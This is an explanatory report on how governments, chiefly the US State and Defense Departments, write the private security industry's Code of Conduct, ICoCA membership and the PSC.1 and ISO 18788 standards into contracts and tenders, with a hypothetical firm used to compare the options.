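# Enforcing codes of conduct through government contracts: private security companies and AI vendors

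## The private security code and the ways a contract can refer to it

A private security company guards people, places or convoys for pay, often with weapons and often outside its home country. Governments hire these companies to protect embassies, aid projects and supply routes where the local police cannot do it and their own soldiers are too few. Since 2010 the industry has had a common set of rules, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers ("the Code"). The Code is voluntary, but a government that hires guards can write it into the contract, and a company that then ignores it risks losing the work. The United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have all tried this, in different ways. Governments now also buy AI models from developers that have made public promises about safety, which raises the question of whether they could use contracts to hold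 those developers to their promises too.

### Why governments hire guards, and what happened in Nisour Square

Many states cut their armies after the Cold War, and private firms took over some of the guarding. Buzatu, a facilitator of the talks that produced the Code, writes in the 2015 history *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* that the industry then grew quickly and sent unprecedented numbers of guards to Afghanistan and Iraq. Critics complained that these guards worked in a "legal vacuum".

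A widely known example of the complaint came on 16 September 2007, when guards from Blackwater, an American firm that protected US diplomats under a State Department contract, opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square, Baghdad, and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. It was unclear which court could try them. An order from the occupation period shielded foreign contractors from Iraqi prosecution, and the US statute on crimes by Defense Department contractors did not clearly cover State Department contractors.

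Buzatu doubts that the market will solve the problem by driving customers away from brutal firms, because a new client may never learn how a firm behaved on its last job, and clients disagree about what counts as behaving badly. The contract also obliges the firm to protect a particular person or building, and the people in the surrounding streets are not party to it, so a client can be satisfied with guards whom the neighbourhood has good reason to fear.

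### The Montreux Document, the Code and the two standards

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had begun talks among governments before the killings. In 2008 the talks produced the Montreux Document, which is addressed to states and initially had the support of 17. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* (Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, 2016) explains that part one restates the duties that international law already places on states that hire security companies, states where the companies work and states where they have their headquarters. Part one also clarifies the legal status of the companies and their staff, and the law that applies to them directly. Part two collects good practices for contracts, licences and oversight. The document is not legally binding, though the duties in part one exist independently of it. By 2016, 53 states and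 three international organisations had joined.

Two years later, in November 2010, fifty-eight companies signed a code of their own, the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2010), which the ICRC reprints in its casebook. Its rules on conduct require guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid force. Guards may fire at people only in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Its rules on management cover how a firm vets and trains its staff, controls its weapons, reports incidents and handles grievances. The 2010 text applies to work in "complex environments", meaning areas of unrest, disaster or conflict where the rule of law has largely broken down and the state has lost some or all of its capacity to cope.

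Under paragraph 14, the Code creates no legal obligations beyond those that national or international law already imposes. Under paragraph 19, a company must follow the Code even when its contract with a client leaves it out. Together, these paragraphs mean that a client cannot enforce the Code against a company unless their contract includes it.

Signing the code was easy. The official list, *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers Signatory Companies* (2012), has an entry for a maritime firm in Cyprus that gives the name of the operations director who signed, the date, and the note "by letter". By September 2013 the code had 708 signatories, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013). Paragraph 8 of the code describes signature as "the first step in a process towards full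 compliance". A firm then had to build internal procedures and, once an oversight body existed, get that body's certification and submit to continuing audits.

A rule such as "treat all persons humanely" is hard to audit, so the drafters also gave themselves 18 months to produce measurable standards. PSC.1, an American standard published in 2012 by ASIS International, the security professionals' association, turns the Code and the Montreux Document into requirements for how a company runs itself. ISO 18788, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2015, sets similar requirements internationally. Both are management standards. They require a company to assess its risks (including the risk of harming local people), write procedures for matters such as vetting, training, weapons and the use of force, check through internal audits that staff follow them, and correct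 any problems it finds. Auditors from an independent certification body then examine records and sites to decide whether this management system exists and works, but they do not certify that the company's guards have never misused force.

The Code has changed since 2010. The version now in force, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), no longer mentions "Signatory Companies". Its duties fall on "Member and Affiliate Companies", the firms that have joined the oversight body. The 2010 definition of security services covered guarding and any other work for which staff carry or operate a weapon. The 2021 definition adds prisons, crowd management, guard dogs and intelligence work, among other things. The rules now apply wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses or civilian harm, with complex environments as one example. A contract that refers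 to "the Code" without a date is therefore ambiguous. For example, the 2021 text covers unarmed crowd control in a stable capital city, but the 2010 text does not.

### How the Association works

The oversight body opened in Geneva in September 2013 as the International Code of Conduct Association ("the Association", or ICoCA). Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on its board. *The Articles of Association* normally require eight votes for a board decision, including at least two from each group. Companies therefore cannot outvote the civil society groups, but three of the four industry directors can block a decision that everyone else supports. The rule can also hold up the board's work. At the April 2026 meeting, too few industry directors attended for a quorum, so the board could not formally adopt any resolution.

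Companies take part at one of three levels. A certified member has shown the Association a current certificate under a standard that the board recognises (PSC.1 and ISO 18788 both qualify), has supplied further information about how its operations affect human rights, and has publicly declared that it intends to follow the Code. The Association's certification lasts three years. Its general assembly approved the certification procedure only in 2015, some time after the Association opened (ICoCA, 2015). A transitional member has promised to reach certification by a deadline. An affiliate has no deadline and no vote, but the Association still monitors it.

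To monitor companies, the secretariat follows public reports and hears from civil society groups. Each company also submits a written assessment of its own performance, and the executive director can order a field review. When the secretariat finds a problem, it first discusses it with the company. If the board decides that the company has broken the Code, it requests corrective action within a set period. The board opens suspension proceedings only if the company fails to take reasonable steps in that time or fails to act in good faith.

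According to ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint*, anyone who has suffered harm, or has reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, may complain. The Articles are narrower and refer to complaints that allege harm to the complainant. The Association first directs the complainant to a grievance procedure, usually the company's own. If the complainant objects that this procedure is unfair, inaccessible or useless, the secretariat examines the objection, and the board may recommend mediation or changes. The Association is not a court and cannot order the company to pay anyone, but it can suspend a company that refuses to cooperate or end its membership. In 2025 ICoCA received 14 complaints, 10 of them against member companies.

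The most recent figures, from the minutes of that April 2026 board meeting, are 189 security companies, more than half of them certified, and 10 member governments (ICoCA, 2026). The last full breakdown is from the end of October 2025, when ICoCA had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates, along with 60 civil society groups and eight governments: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay (ICoCA, 2025). Belize and Panama have joined since.

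These numbers are small compared with the 708 signatures of 2013. The comparison is rough, because some of the signatories will have closed or merged, but it suggests that most firms willing to send a letter were not willing to accept monitoring. The secretariat told the board that the firms that did join did so mainly because of tenders, as buyers in markets such as Iraq and Somalia were increasingly asking for certification. It also said that clients drive about 90 per cent of market demand. The minutes cite no survey for either claim. Still, an organisation that wanted to flatter itself would more likely have credited its mission, which the secretariat mentioned as a reason for only some companies.

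### Four things a buyer can demand

A government that wants to use the Code in a contract has to decide which of four things to ask for. People who draft tenders do not always distinguish between them.

The weakest requirement is that the firm has signed the Code. An official checks this by looking for the firm's name on the old list or asking for a copy of the letter, without examining the firm's conduct. The requirement is also very hard to breach, because nothing a firm's guards have done since 2010 changes the fact that it signed that year. A firm founded last year cannot meet the requirement, since the current Code has no signatory status, so the buyer would have to accept a substitute, such as a new written declaration.

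A contractual promise to comply with the Code, by contrast, gives the Code the legal force it lacks under paragraph 14. Bad conduct can then be a breach in itself, and the buyer does not have to wait for an outside body to react. But the buyer must also check compliance or pay someone to do it, and if the firm is outside the Association, no one else is responsible for checking.

A further difficulty is that many of the Code's paragraphs, including the firearms rule, oblige the company to "require" something of its staff. If a guard shoots a bystander, the company can argue that it kept its promise because it required him to hold his fire and trained him to do so, even though he broke the rule. Whether that defence would succeed depends on the contract and the court. A buyer who wants the company to answer for what its guards do, as well as for its instructions to them, should write that into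 the contract separately.

A buyer that requires membership leaves most of the checking to the Association and needs only to consult its public list. Contracts usually require "good standing", meaning that the Association has neither suspended the firm nor ended its membership. The firm then breaches the contract by losing that status, not by the misconduct itself. Because the board must first give the firm time to correct itself, the breach can come long after the misconduct. If a guard kills someone, his employer will still be a member in good standing the next day, and quite possibly a year later. The buyer may not hear of the problem in the meantime, since the Association handles its reviews under confidentiality rules and decides case by case whether to publish anything. The buyer must also specify which level it requires, because "member" in the strict sense excludes affiliates, which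 were 70 of the 177 companies in October 2025.

The last option is to require a certificate. For PSC.1 or ISO 18788, an independent certification body paid by the firm does the checking, and the firm is in breach if the certificate lapses or the auditors withdraw it. A single shooting would normally lead to withdrawal only if it exposed a failure in the management system, for instance that the firm had never investigated earlier incidents. The buyer must specify which certificate it requires, because there are several. The Association's own certification requires a PSC.1 or similar certificate plus the extra information and monitoring described above. Transitional members also receive a certificate. ICoCA (2024) issued one to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, that a careless procurement officer could easily mistake for full certification. It attests that the firm passed a review of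 its policies and procedures and committed to obtaining full certification by the end of 2026.

### Where a demand can sit in a tender

The same words have different effects in different parts of a tender, the process in which a buyer invites bids and picks a winner.

When a demand is an eligibility condition, the buyer rejects any firm that fails it, whatever the quality or price of the offer. This gives the demand the most force at the start but possibly the least later, because a condition for bidding does not by itself oblige the winner to keep meeting it. ICoCA's *Private Security Services* (2021), a guide for buyers, recommends a clause requiring a bidder to "currently" be a member or affiliate in good standing and to confirm that it complies with the Code. The clause sensibly combines two of the four demands, but the guide places it in the request for proposals, where "currently" most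 naturally refers to the day of the bid. A buyer who wants the firm to remain a member throughout the contract has to require that in the contract as well.

An award criterion is less strict because it only gives bidders points for a quality, such as holding a certificate, and the buyer weighs those points against price and the other criteria. A firm without the certificate can still win if its price is low enough, so the criterion's effect depends on how much weight the buyer gives it.

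A performance clause binds the winning company while the contract runs. A promise to comply with the code belongs here, along with the penalties for breaking it. The guide advises buyers to set out performance indicators, a duty to report incidents, liability for harm and rules for termination. Buyers can also use a performance clause to require something the company does not yet have. Where certified companies are scarce, the guide suggests requiring the contractor to work towards affiliate status, then membership, then certification.

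Guard work often passes from a large international firm to a small local one, and a flow-down clause extends the main contractor's duties to the subcontractor. Paragraph 18 of the Code already requires something similar of member and affiliate companies, which must include compliance with the Code in their subcontracts, and the guide adds that the main contractor should remain answerable. But the large firm's membership of the Association does not cover the subcontractor, which may have no link to the Association unless the flow-down clause requires one. This seems to be a real gap, since in April 2026 the Association's secretariat listed oversight of certified companies that subcontract to smaller firms among its priorities.

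### One invented firm

A hypothetical firm, Tarn Guarding, signed the Code by letter in November 2010 but never joined the Association. It holds a current PSC.1 certificate from an accredited auditor and is now bidding to guard an embassy.

| What the tender demands | Does Tarn meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Has signed the Code | Yes | Its name is on the old list |
| Promises to comply with the Code | Yes, if it accepts the clause | Any firm can promise; the buyer must check |
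| Is a member or affiliate in good standing | No | It never joined |
| Holds a PSC.1 certificate | Yes | Its auditor issued one |
| Holds the Association's certification | No | Only the Association can grant it |

Tarn gets a "yes" in the first row even though it has not taken the main step that signing was supposed to lead to. The text it signed required signatories to seek certification from the oversight body once that body existed. The Association has offered certification for about a decade, and Tarn has not applied, but it would still satisfy a demand for signature.

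The promise raises a similar problem. If the contract refers to the 2010 text as a whole, Tarn is arguably in breach on the first day, for the same reason. If it refers to the amended text, Tarn can reply that its duties apply to member and affiliate companies and that Tarn is neither. A careful drafter would avoid both arguments by requiring the contractor to follow the conduct and management rules of the 2021 version as though it were a member.

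Tarn differs from a member in who hears complaints about it. A villager with a complaint against Tarn can go to Tarn, its auditor or the embassy, but not to the Association, which takes complaints only about its own members and affiliates. The table is not evidence that Tarn's guards are worse than a member's. Tarn's auditors may well know more about its daily operations than the Association's small secretariat knows about many affiliates.

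Tarn could still win, depending on where the embassy puts the membership requirement. If membership is an eligibility condition, the embassy never opens Tarn's offer. If it is an award criterion, Tarn loses some points but may make them up with a lower price. If the embassy uses a performance clause that gives the winner, say, twelve months to join, Tarn can win without being a member and will be in breach only if it has not joined by the deadline.

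## Membership as a condition for bidding: the US State Department

The State Department, Blackwater's client in Baghdad, decided to reserve its most dangerous guard work for members of the Association. It did this through Worldwide Protective Services (WPS), its programme for hiring armed guards and bodyguards for diplomats in high-threat places. Tender notices and rulings on bidders' complaints suggest that the Department first raised the idea in 2013, made membership a requirement in 2015 and loosened the requirement in 2020. The Association, however, describes membership as mandatory since 2013.

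### How WPS works

ICoCA's case study of the programme starts with the 1983 bombing of the US embassy in Beirut. In 1986 Congress passed a law that let private companies compete for security work at American missions, and the Department hired its first such company in 1994, during unrest in Haiti. A worldwide bodyguard contract followed in 2000, under which DynCorp worked in the former Yugoslavia. The first contract under the WPS name came in 2010. The blog Feral Jundi (2010) copied the list of winners from the official notice: Aegis, DynCorp, EOD Technology, Global Strategies Group, International Development Solutions, SOC, Torres and Triple Canopy.

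Each of these eight firms had won a base contract from the Department, which let it compete with the others for "task orders" to provide guards at particular missions. Nearly all the money is in the task orders. Under the second WPS contract, the base contract guaranteed a firm only $10,000 of orders, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *Interested Party* (2016). Torres held a base contract from 2010 and never received a task order. A "WPS contractor" may therefore never have guarded anyone under WPS, which makes it harder to compare award dates with membership dates.

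### From a plan to a requirement

The Department announced its plan on 16 August 2013, a month before the Association opened. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records the announcement under the heading *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct into Worldwide Protective Services*, but the text was less definite. It said that the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the part of the Department that protects its staff, "anticipates incorporating membership" as a requirement for bidding on the next WPS contract, provided that work on the Code went forward as expected and the Association attracted "significant industry participation". A fuller copy on the blog Skeptical Bureaucrat (2013) adds that the bureau also expected the next contract to require "demonstrated conformance" with PSC.1. Moran, a commentator in Geneva, called the plans tentative at the time.

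The condition about participation protected the Department, since requiring membership in an association with few members would have left it with few bidders. It also gave companies a reason to join, because a firm that disliked the rule could avoid it only if most of its rivals stayed out too. If they joined and it didn't, it would lose the chance to bid.

The announcement concerned only the next contract, so the case study is wrong to say that WPS contractors have had to produce a letter from the Association since 2013. The Department asked for bids on the second contract on 15 May 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that rules on complaints from disappointed bidders, described the process in *Torres-Advanced Enterprise Solutions, LLC* (2016). The Department checked each bid against a list of minimum requirements, pass or fail, before considering past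 performance and price.

GAO did not list those minimums in its ruling. The best evidence for a membership requirement is the US government's national action plan, extracted in Global NAPs' *USA*. According to the plan, the Department made "membership-in-good-standing" in the Association a requirement for bidding on the second contract, and contractors also had to confirm that they met standards consistent with the Code. The plan does not reproduce the clause, so it is unclear whether a company had to be a member when it bid or could join after winning.

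### The letter and the sixty days

The wording for the third contract, WPS III, is public, and it changed during the tender. Under the Department's advance notice of 6 February 2020, republished as SAM Daily's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020), every bidder would have to provide a letter from the Association showing that it was "a member or transitional member in good standing" and that the Association had neither suspended nor terminated it. The Department offered no extra time.

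By 29 May the Department had changed the rule so that only firms selected for award needed the letter, according to the notice SAM Daily carried under that date. These firms had 60 days after the award to obtain it, but they needed it before starting work on any task order. HigherGov's *Worldwide Protective Services III (WPS III)* (2020) shows that the Department kept this wording in its last update on 1 July. Bids closed on 10 July.

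Tarn Guarding, the invented firm with a PSC.1 certificate and no membership, would have to be American to bid, because WPS is open only to US companies. If it were, the February wording would have required it to join the Association before bidding, while the May wording would have let it apply after winning. It would not need full certification within the 60 days, because the Department accepts transitional members. Affiliates do not qualify, contrary to the case study.

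The Department nevertheless checked membership at the start. According to GAO's *Continuity Global Solutions* (2020), the minimum requirements for WPS III covered experience, foreign ownership and membership of the Association, and a bid that failed any of them "will be excluded from further consideration". The two documents are consistent if a bidder outside the Association could pass by showing that it could join in time. That seems the most natural reading, but it makes the check much less strict than requiring bidders to be members already.

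The Department gave no reason for the change. It seems to have taken the new wording from the neighbouring paragraph on Top Secret clearance, which already allowed winners 60 days in the February notice. A winner must "obtain and maintain" its clearance, and under the May notice the Department may end the contract if even an interim clearance takes more than six months. The paragraph on the Association does not require the winner to maintain its membership or give the Department a right to terminate. A company cannot start work without a letter, but the notice has no provision for a company that submits its letter in 2021 and loses its good standing in 2025.

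The contracts may be stricter than the notice. Susan Benda, a legal adviser at the US mission in Geneva who represents the United States on the Association's board, writes in an undated statement for ICoCA that the contracts "expressly require" the contractor to comply with the Code. If so, the Department requires both membership and compliance, and it could act on misconduct directly.

### Teams, PSC.1 and subcontractors

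Companies often bid for large contracts together, so in both 2020 notices the Department required the letter to show that every company in the team is a member in good standing. A joint venture formed for one tender has no history of its own, and without this requirement a firm outside the Association could qualify through a partner's membership.

In 2013 the State Department planned to require "demonstrated conformance" with PSC.1. The requirement it adopted in 2020 is weaker, because a company only has to "confirm in writing" that it meets the standard, which it can do without an auditor. This makes little difference for a certified member, which needed an auditor's certificate to reach that level, but it could make a large difference for a transitional member, since neither its letter nor its own written confirmation proves that an independent auditor has ever examined it.

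Any subcontractor that provides security services under the contract must be a member of the Association in good standing. The wording does not mention transitional members, so read literally, it would require a small local subcontractor to hold a higher status than the multinational that hired it. The Department probably did not intend that, but a cautious main contractor would ask before signing. The main contractor would also have to turn away local firms that have joined only as affiliates.

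The main contractor has to pass such duties on. The supplier terms of GardaWorld Federal Services (2023), one of the WPS III contractors, show how this is usually done. The company copies federal clauses on matters such as working hours and the minimum wage into its supplier agreements, but replaces "Government" with GardaWorld and the Department's contracting officer with GardaWorld's representative. Only the clauses on audit rights keep their original definitions. A supplier therefore answers to GardaWorld for most of these duties. If a main contractor passes on the membership rule in the same way, it becomes responsible for noticing when a subcontractor loses its standing, though it may be very reluctant to discover this halfway through a job.

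### Were the winners members?

On 12 February 2016 the Department awarded base contracts to seven of the eight bidders for the second contract, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *The Worldwide Protective Services (WPS) 2 program provides comprehensive protective security services* (2016). Anyssa Boyer of the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies, who prepared the Association's case study, claims that "the listed" companies were not members when the Department hired them under the second contract and at the beginning of the third. It is unclear whether she means all the companies or only those that obtained certification late. If she is right about even one of the 2016 winners, the Department may have ignored its own membership condition the first time the condition applied.

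| Winner in February 2016 | What the case study reports |
|---|---|
| Aegis | Member for more than five years; certification under way in 2017/18 |
| GardaWorld | The same |
| SOC | The same |
| Triple Canopy | The same |
| Sallyport | Certified member since 2022 |
| Sterling (listed as Acuity-Janus) | Acuity certified since 2022; Janus's Somali company a member since 2023 |
| Chenega-Patriot | Formerly a member; no longer provides security services |

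Sterling and Acuity-Janus are probably one business under successive names. This is an inference from their shared location. The award notice gives Sterling's address as Lenoir City, Tennessee, and Janus Global Operations is based in the same town, according to GAO's *SOC LLC* (2019).

We can't tell from these dates who was a member in February 2016. The study mentions events of 2023, so "more than five years" may mean only since about 2018. The dates for Sallyport and Acuity are certification dates, and a company can belong to the Association for years before it is certified. Certification was new in 2016, and even the four established members in the table were still going through it in 2017/18. A search for certified members among the 2016 winners would therefore have found none of those four, whatever their membership status.

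The study's account of the third contract can be reconciled with the rule. The study dates that contract from December 2021, but HigherGov, which compiles federal contract data, records that SOC and GardaWorld received their base contracts in February 2021. December is the month of a later task order, over which SOC complained to GAO. Under the 60-day rule, a company that was not in the Association on the day of the award could comply by joining before the end of April. A company that joined as a transitional member in 2021 could plausibly have been certified in 2022.

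The second contract is harder to explain. GAO recorded that the Department found that all eight bidders met the minimum requirements. Perhaps the study confused certification with membership, or the Department accepted a promise to join, or nobody checked properly.

The behaviour of rival companies is weak evidence for the first explanation. Torres, the only loser, attacked the records of four winners, including Sallyport, citing lawsuits, a news report and an inspector's findings. In *Aegis Defense Services, LLC* (GAO, 2016), Aegis tried to overturn the award to Chenega-Patriot, arguing that its rival had misused confidential information. A missing membership would have been a simpler complaint than any of these. It is not among Torres's main arguments or in Jackson Kelly's account of the Aegis case, though lawyers can miss things and neither text covers every argument.

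It also matters which companies did any guarding. Sweetspot's *WPS-2*, another compilation of federal contract data, counts only twelve task orders under the second contract for a pool of seven companies, so a winner outside the Association may never have guarded a diplomat under it. Janus is the most worrying case, because the Department chose it in 2019 to protect the US mission in Somalia, apparently under the second contract. If Janus was then outside the Association, a non-member was supplying armed guards in the kind of place the rule was meant for. The Association could settle the question by publishing its membership lists for those years, with transitional members marked. Until it does, the conflict over the second contract remains unresolved, although confusion between membership and certification seems a more likely explanation than the Department overlooking its own rule.

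The Aegis case also shows that the Department was under little outside pressure to check bidders' membership. GAO dismissed the complaint without ruling on the alleged misuse, because a company that has won a place in the pool cannot challenge another winner's place. Seven of the eight bidders won places, so only Torres, the losing bidder, could complain to GAO that a successful rival was not a member.

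### Did DynCorp lose its place over membership?

GAO's account of the competition does not support the case study's further claim that Torres, International Development Solutions, Global Integrated Security (the Global Strategies Group of the 2010 list) and DynCorp received no new contracts because they were neither certified members nor affiliates. If true, the claim would be strong evidence that the membership rule affected who won contracts.

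Torres bid and met the minimum requirements, but it lost because the Department had no confidence in its past performance. The evaluators reviewed 23 pieces of evidence, mostly about ordinary embassy guard contracts, and found very poor work at five of 13 locations. Most of the criticism concerned management and administration. At one consulate, Torres had left major items off its invoices for months. Membership played no part in the decision, which GAO upheld.

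The other three firms are not on GAO's list of companies that submitted bids on time, so the Department had no offers from them to reject. They may have chosen not to bid because they did not want to join the Association, but they may equally have had commercial reasons or have bid with other companies under another name. The study offers no evidence for its explanation, part of which is implausible because certification had barely become available when bids were due in 2015.

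The Department excluded Continuity Global Solutions from the WPS III competition at the first stage for lack of experience. Bidders had to have supplied bodyguards, armed guards and emergency response teams in dangerous places abroad, and the Department decided that Continuity's guards in Pakistan had protected buildings and the people inside them without acting as bodyguards. Continuity complained that it had met the same minimum requirements in 2015. No company of that name bid then, so it was probably Torres under a new name. If so, Torres had now lost twice on grounds unrelated to the Association.

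The rule may still have drawn companies into the Association, even if it never excluded one that refused to join. Boyer thinks Sallyport and the others probably joined to meet their contractual obligations, and the Association's secretariat says most of its members joined because of tenders.

### Which guards the rule covers

Benda describes the rule more narrowly than the case study does, as applying to contracts for missions "in certain areas of heightened threat". She says these contracts account for a significant share of US spending on guards for its missions worldwide, which implies that much of that spending falls outside the rule.

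The rest goes largely to local guard contracts, under which companies guard the gates, walls and residences of ordinary embassies. The Department buys these separately from WPS. Torres held such contracts in Peru, Panama, Mozambique and elsewhere while it was in the WPS pool but had no work there. The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, Directorate of International Programs* (2016) put local guard and personal protection contracts together at more than $1.6 billion. Neither Benda's statement nor the WPS notices extend the membership rule to local guards. An embassy could require membership in its own tender, but the WPS rule does not oblige it to.

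The dividing line does not follow danger very closely either. Continuity's guards in Pakistan worked under local guard contracts that began in 2012, with the latest due to run to the end of 2023. When the Department assessed the company's bid for WPS III, it accepted those contracts as proof of armed guarding and emergency response, for which it counted only work in a "high risk, high threat environment". So the Department considered Pakistan dangerous enough for work there to count as experience for WPS, but bought guards there outside WPS. Unless the Pakistan contracts had their own membership clause, a company could guard Americans there without belonging to the Association.

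### The American position in 2026

The United States helped to found the Association and has a seat on its board, but its membership looked less secure after President Trump ordered a review in 2025 of the international organisations that the country belongs to or supports. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026 (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026), he ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 35 of them outside the United Nations. The Association is not on the list. The list does include the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact, a loose coalition that also has companies among its members, so the Association was not too small or unusual to attract attention. The president's review "remains ongoing", according to the memorandum.

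The United States was almost certainly still a member in April 2026. The board counted ten member governments that month, which matches the eight from October 2025, including the United States, plus Belize and Panama. If the United States had left, the total would still be ten only if another government had joined unnoticed.

The rule also appears to stand, because it is part of contracts that are still running. GardaWorld's WPS III contract lasts ten years from February 2021 if the Department exercises every yearly option. SOC's contract had the same end date until the Department shortened the period for new orders to end in February 2026. If the United States left the Association, that alone would not remove the clause, because American companies could remain members and the Association could keep issuing their letters. To end the rule, the Department would have to amend the existing contracts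 or leave the requirement out of the next one.

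## Certification instead of membership: the US Defense Department

The Defense Department hires contractors to guard people, sites and supplies in places where American forces operate. Its standard contract clause requires them to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788, the two management standards for security companies, but does not mention the Association or the Code. The clause doesn't require contractors to be certified, although the House of Representatives tried to make certification compulsory.

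### How the certificate became optional

Section 862 of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2008 required the Department to regulate how contractors select, train and equip guards in combat areas. The Department of Defense (2011) issued the final rule, 32 CFR part 159, in August 2011. It covers matters such as guards' qualifications, training and background checks.

Section 833 of the act for fiscal 2011 introduced industry standards. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, reproduces the section alongside the House's earlier version. The House wanted every security contractor to have a third party certify that it followed set standards, "as a condition for award". The Senate committee's bill had no such provision, and negotiators for the two chambers agreed on a weaker version. The final text gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to find out whether the private sector had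 developed standards and a way to certify companies against them. If the Secretary decided that the standards would make "a substantial contribution" to security work in combat areas, the Department's regulations had to require compliance, with any exceptions the Secretary thought necessary. If the Secretary decided the same about certification, the regulations could let officials consider certificates when comparing bids, but did not have to.

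The House had proposed an eligibility condition, but Congress instead required contractors to comply with the standards and made the certificate, at most, a criterion for awarding contracts.

In August 2011, the Department of Defense wrote in an interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Contractors Performing Private Security Functions* (2011), that the industry was still developing a suitable standard and that the department would add it once it appeared. The standard, PSC.1, came out in 2012. Two years later the Department of Defense (2014) proposed a clause requiring compliance with it. Nobody commented on the proposal (Department of Defense, 2015), and the clause took effect on 29 January 2015.

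Certificates came up again when the Department revised the clause to accept ISO 18788 as an alternative. The only outside respondent asked it to require contractors to produce a valid certificate from a nationally accredited certification body. In the final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), the Department of Defense refused, saying it had no statutory authority to require one. It wrote that Section 833 only allowed certificates to count as a factor in evaluating proposals.

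This reading is plausible, since Congress considered a compulsory certificate and chose something weaker. But the negotiators said their amendment gave the Secretary "flexibility" to act in the Department's best interests, which would be an odd way to describe a prohibition. The State Department had also already required companies to belong to a private association in order to bid on WPS. Even on its own reading, the Defense Department could have given certified companies credit when comparing bids, but the 2016 rule did not do this.

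### What the clause demands

The clause is number 252.225-7039 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Department's own rules to the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The January 2023 version, DFARS's *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), requires the contractor to "comply with" either the 2012 edition of PSC.1 or ISO 18788, for which it specifies no edition.

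The clause applies only in "designated areas" outside the United States. These are areas of contingency operations (broadly, deployments that may involve fighting), combat operations, peace operations and other significant military operations, plus any other operation or exercise that the regional military commander designates. If a contractor works both inside and outside such an area, the clause covers only the work inside it. The clause would not require a company guarding a Defense Department warehouse in a lawless country to follow either standard if no such operation were under way there.

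Inside those areas, the clause also applies to contractors that are not security companies. The 2011 interim rule gives the example of a supplier of construction materials that hires guards to protect its deliveries. The rules apply to this supplier in an area of contingency operations, but would not apply if it delivered the same materials to a base in Germany. The State Department's rule instead depends on whether the work falls under the WPS programme.

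The wording of today's clause also fits this example awkwardly. Read literally, it requires the supplier itself to comply with a standard written for running a security operation. The Department would presumably accept compliance by the company that employs the guards, since the supplier has to put the substance of the clause into its subcontract with that company. But under the clause, a subcontractor's failure does not reduce the main contractor's duty, so a supplier would be unwise to assume that hiring a compliant guard company is enough.

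The 2016 respondent also wanted the clause to state explicitly that PSC.1 binds subcontractors. The Department replied that it has no contract with subcontractors and so relies on the main contractor to pass the requirement on to them.

A related clause for all agencies, FAR's *Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2016), is narrower. FAR's *Contract clause*, the instruction on when to use it, limits it to areas of combat operations and other significant military operations, and it applies to the latter only if the secretaries of Defense and State agree. Defense contracts have used the Department's own clause instead since 2016, when DoD, GSA and NASA (2016) removed the requirements unique to the Defense Department from the federal clause. The Department had listed PSC.1 among those requirements in 2014, so the federal clause apparently does not impose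 the standard on other agencies' contractors.

### What counts as proof

The clause does not say how a contractor should prove that it complies. An accredited certificate would be good evidence, but lacking one is not a breach. A company can instead show its written procedures and internal audits to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, or it can assert that it complies and offer no evidence unless asked.

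Tarn Guarding, the invented firm with a PSC.1 certificate and no membership, could start work under this clause immediately. If it let its certificate lapse the following year to save the auditor's fee, it would still comply as long as it kept following the standard. The contracting officer, probably without any training in auditing management systems, would then have to check whether the firm was following it.

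### The 2014 statement about membership

According to ICoCA's case study of the State Department's programme, the Defense Department told the Association's general assembly in 2014 that in procurement decisions it would recognise membership as an indicator that a company complies with the Code. The study doesn't quote the statement or name the speaker. It also contains several errors about the State Department's rule, so its paraphrase may be inaccurate.

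Even if the paraphrase is exact, the commitment is very weak. The Department offered to treat membership as evidence of compliance with the Code, but it did not promise to prefer members or turn anyone else away. The contract clause requires compliance with PSC.1 or ISO 18788, not the Code. Membership was also easier to get in 2014 than it is now, because the Association had not yet approved its certification procedure and a member might never have shown anyone an auditor's certificate.

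The Department had good opportunities to turn the statement into a rule when it issued the new clause in January 2015 and when it revised the clause in June 2016. But the 2015, 2016 and 2023 versions neither require membership in the Association nor give it any weight. A company deciding whether to join would have been rash to count on the statement for an advantage in a Defense tender.

### The case for relying on a standard

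The 2016 rule gives only the legal reason for not demanding more, but the Department also has practical reasons. It depends heavily on contractors and often needs them quickly. *The Evolving Contingency Contracting Market* (Grespin 2016), a paper for the US Army War College, reports that in late 2015 the United States had 9,800 military personnel and just over 30,000 contractors of all kinds in Afghanistan. It quotes a senior defence official who expected contractors to make up half of the American force in future deployments. The Department therefore has reason to avoid any rule that reduces the number of bidders or makes them wait for an outside body's approval.

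Such a rule might burden small companies most, because a firm with one or two contracts has less income to cover the cost of audits and membership. According to the 2016 rule, the Department awarded 123 contracts for guard and patrol services abroad in fiscal 2014, 31 of them to small businesses. Not all of that work was in designated areas.

A standard is also a published text that any company can follow. Under a membership rule, competitors with seats on the Association's board could vote on whether a contractor stayed in good standing. The Department might reasonably not want that vote to affect who guards its supplies.

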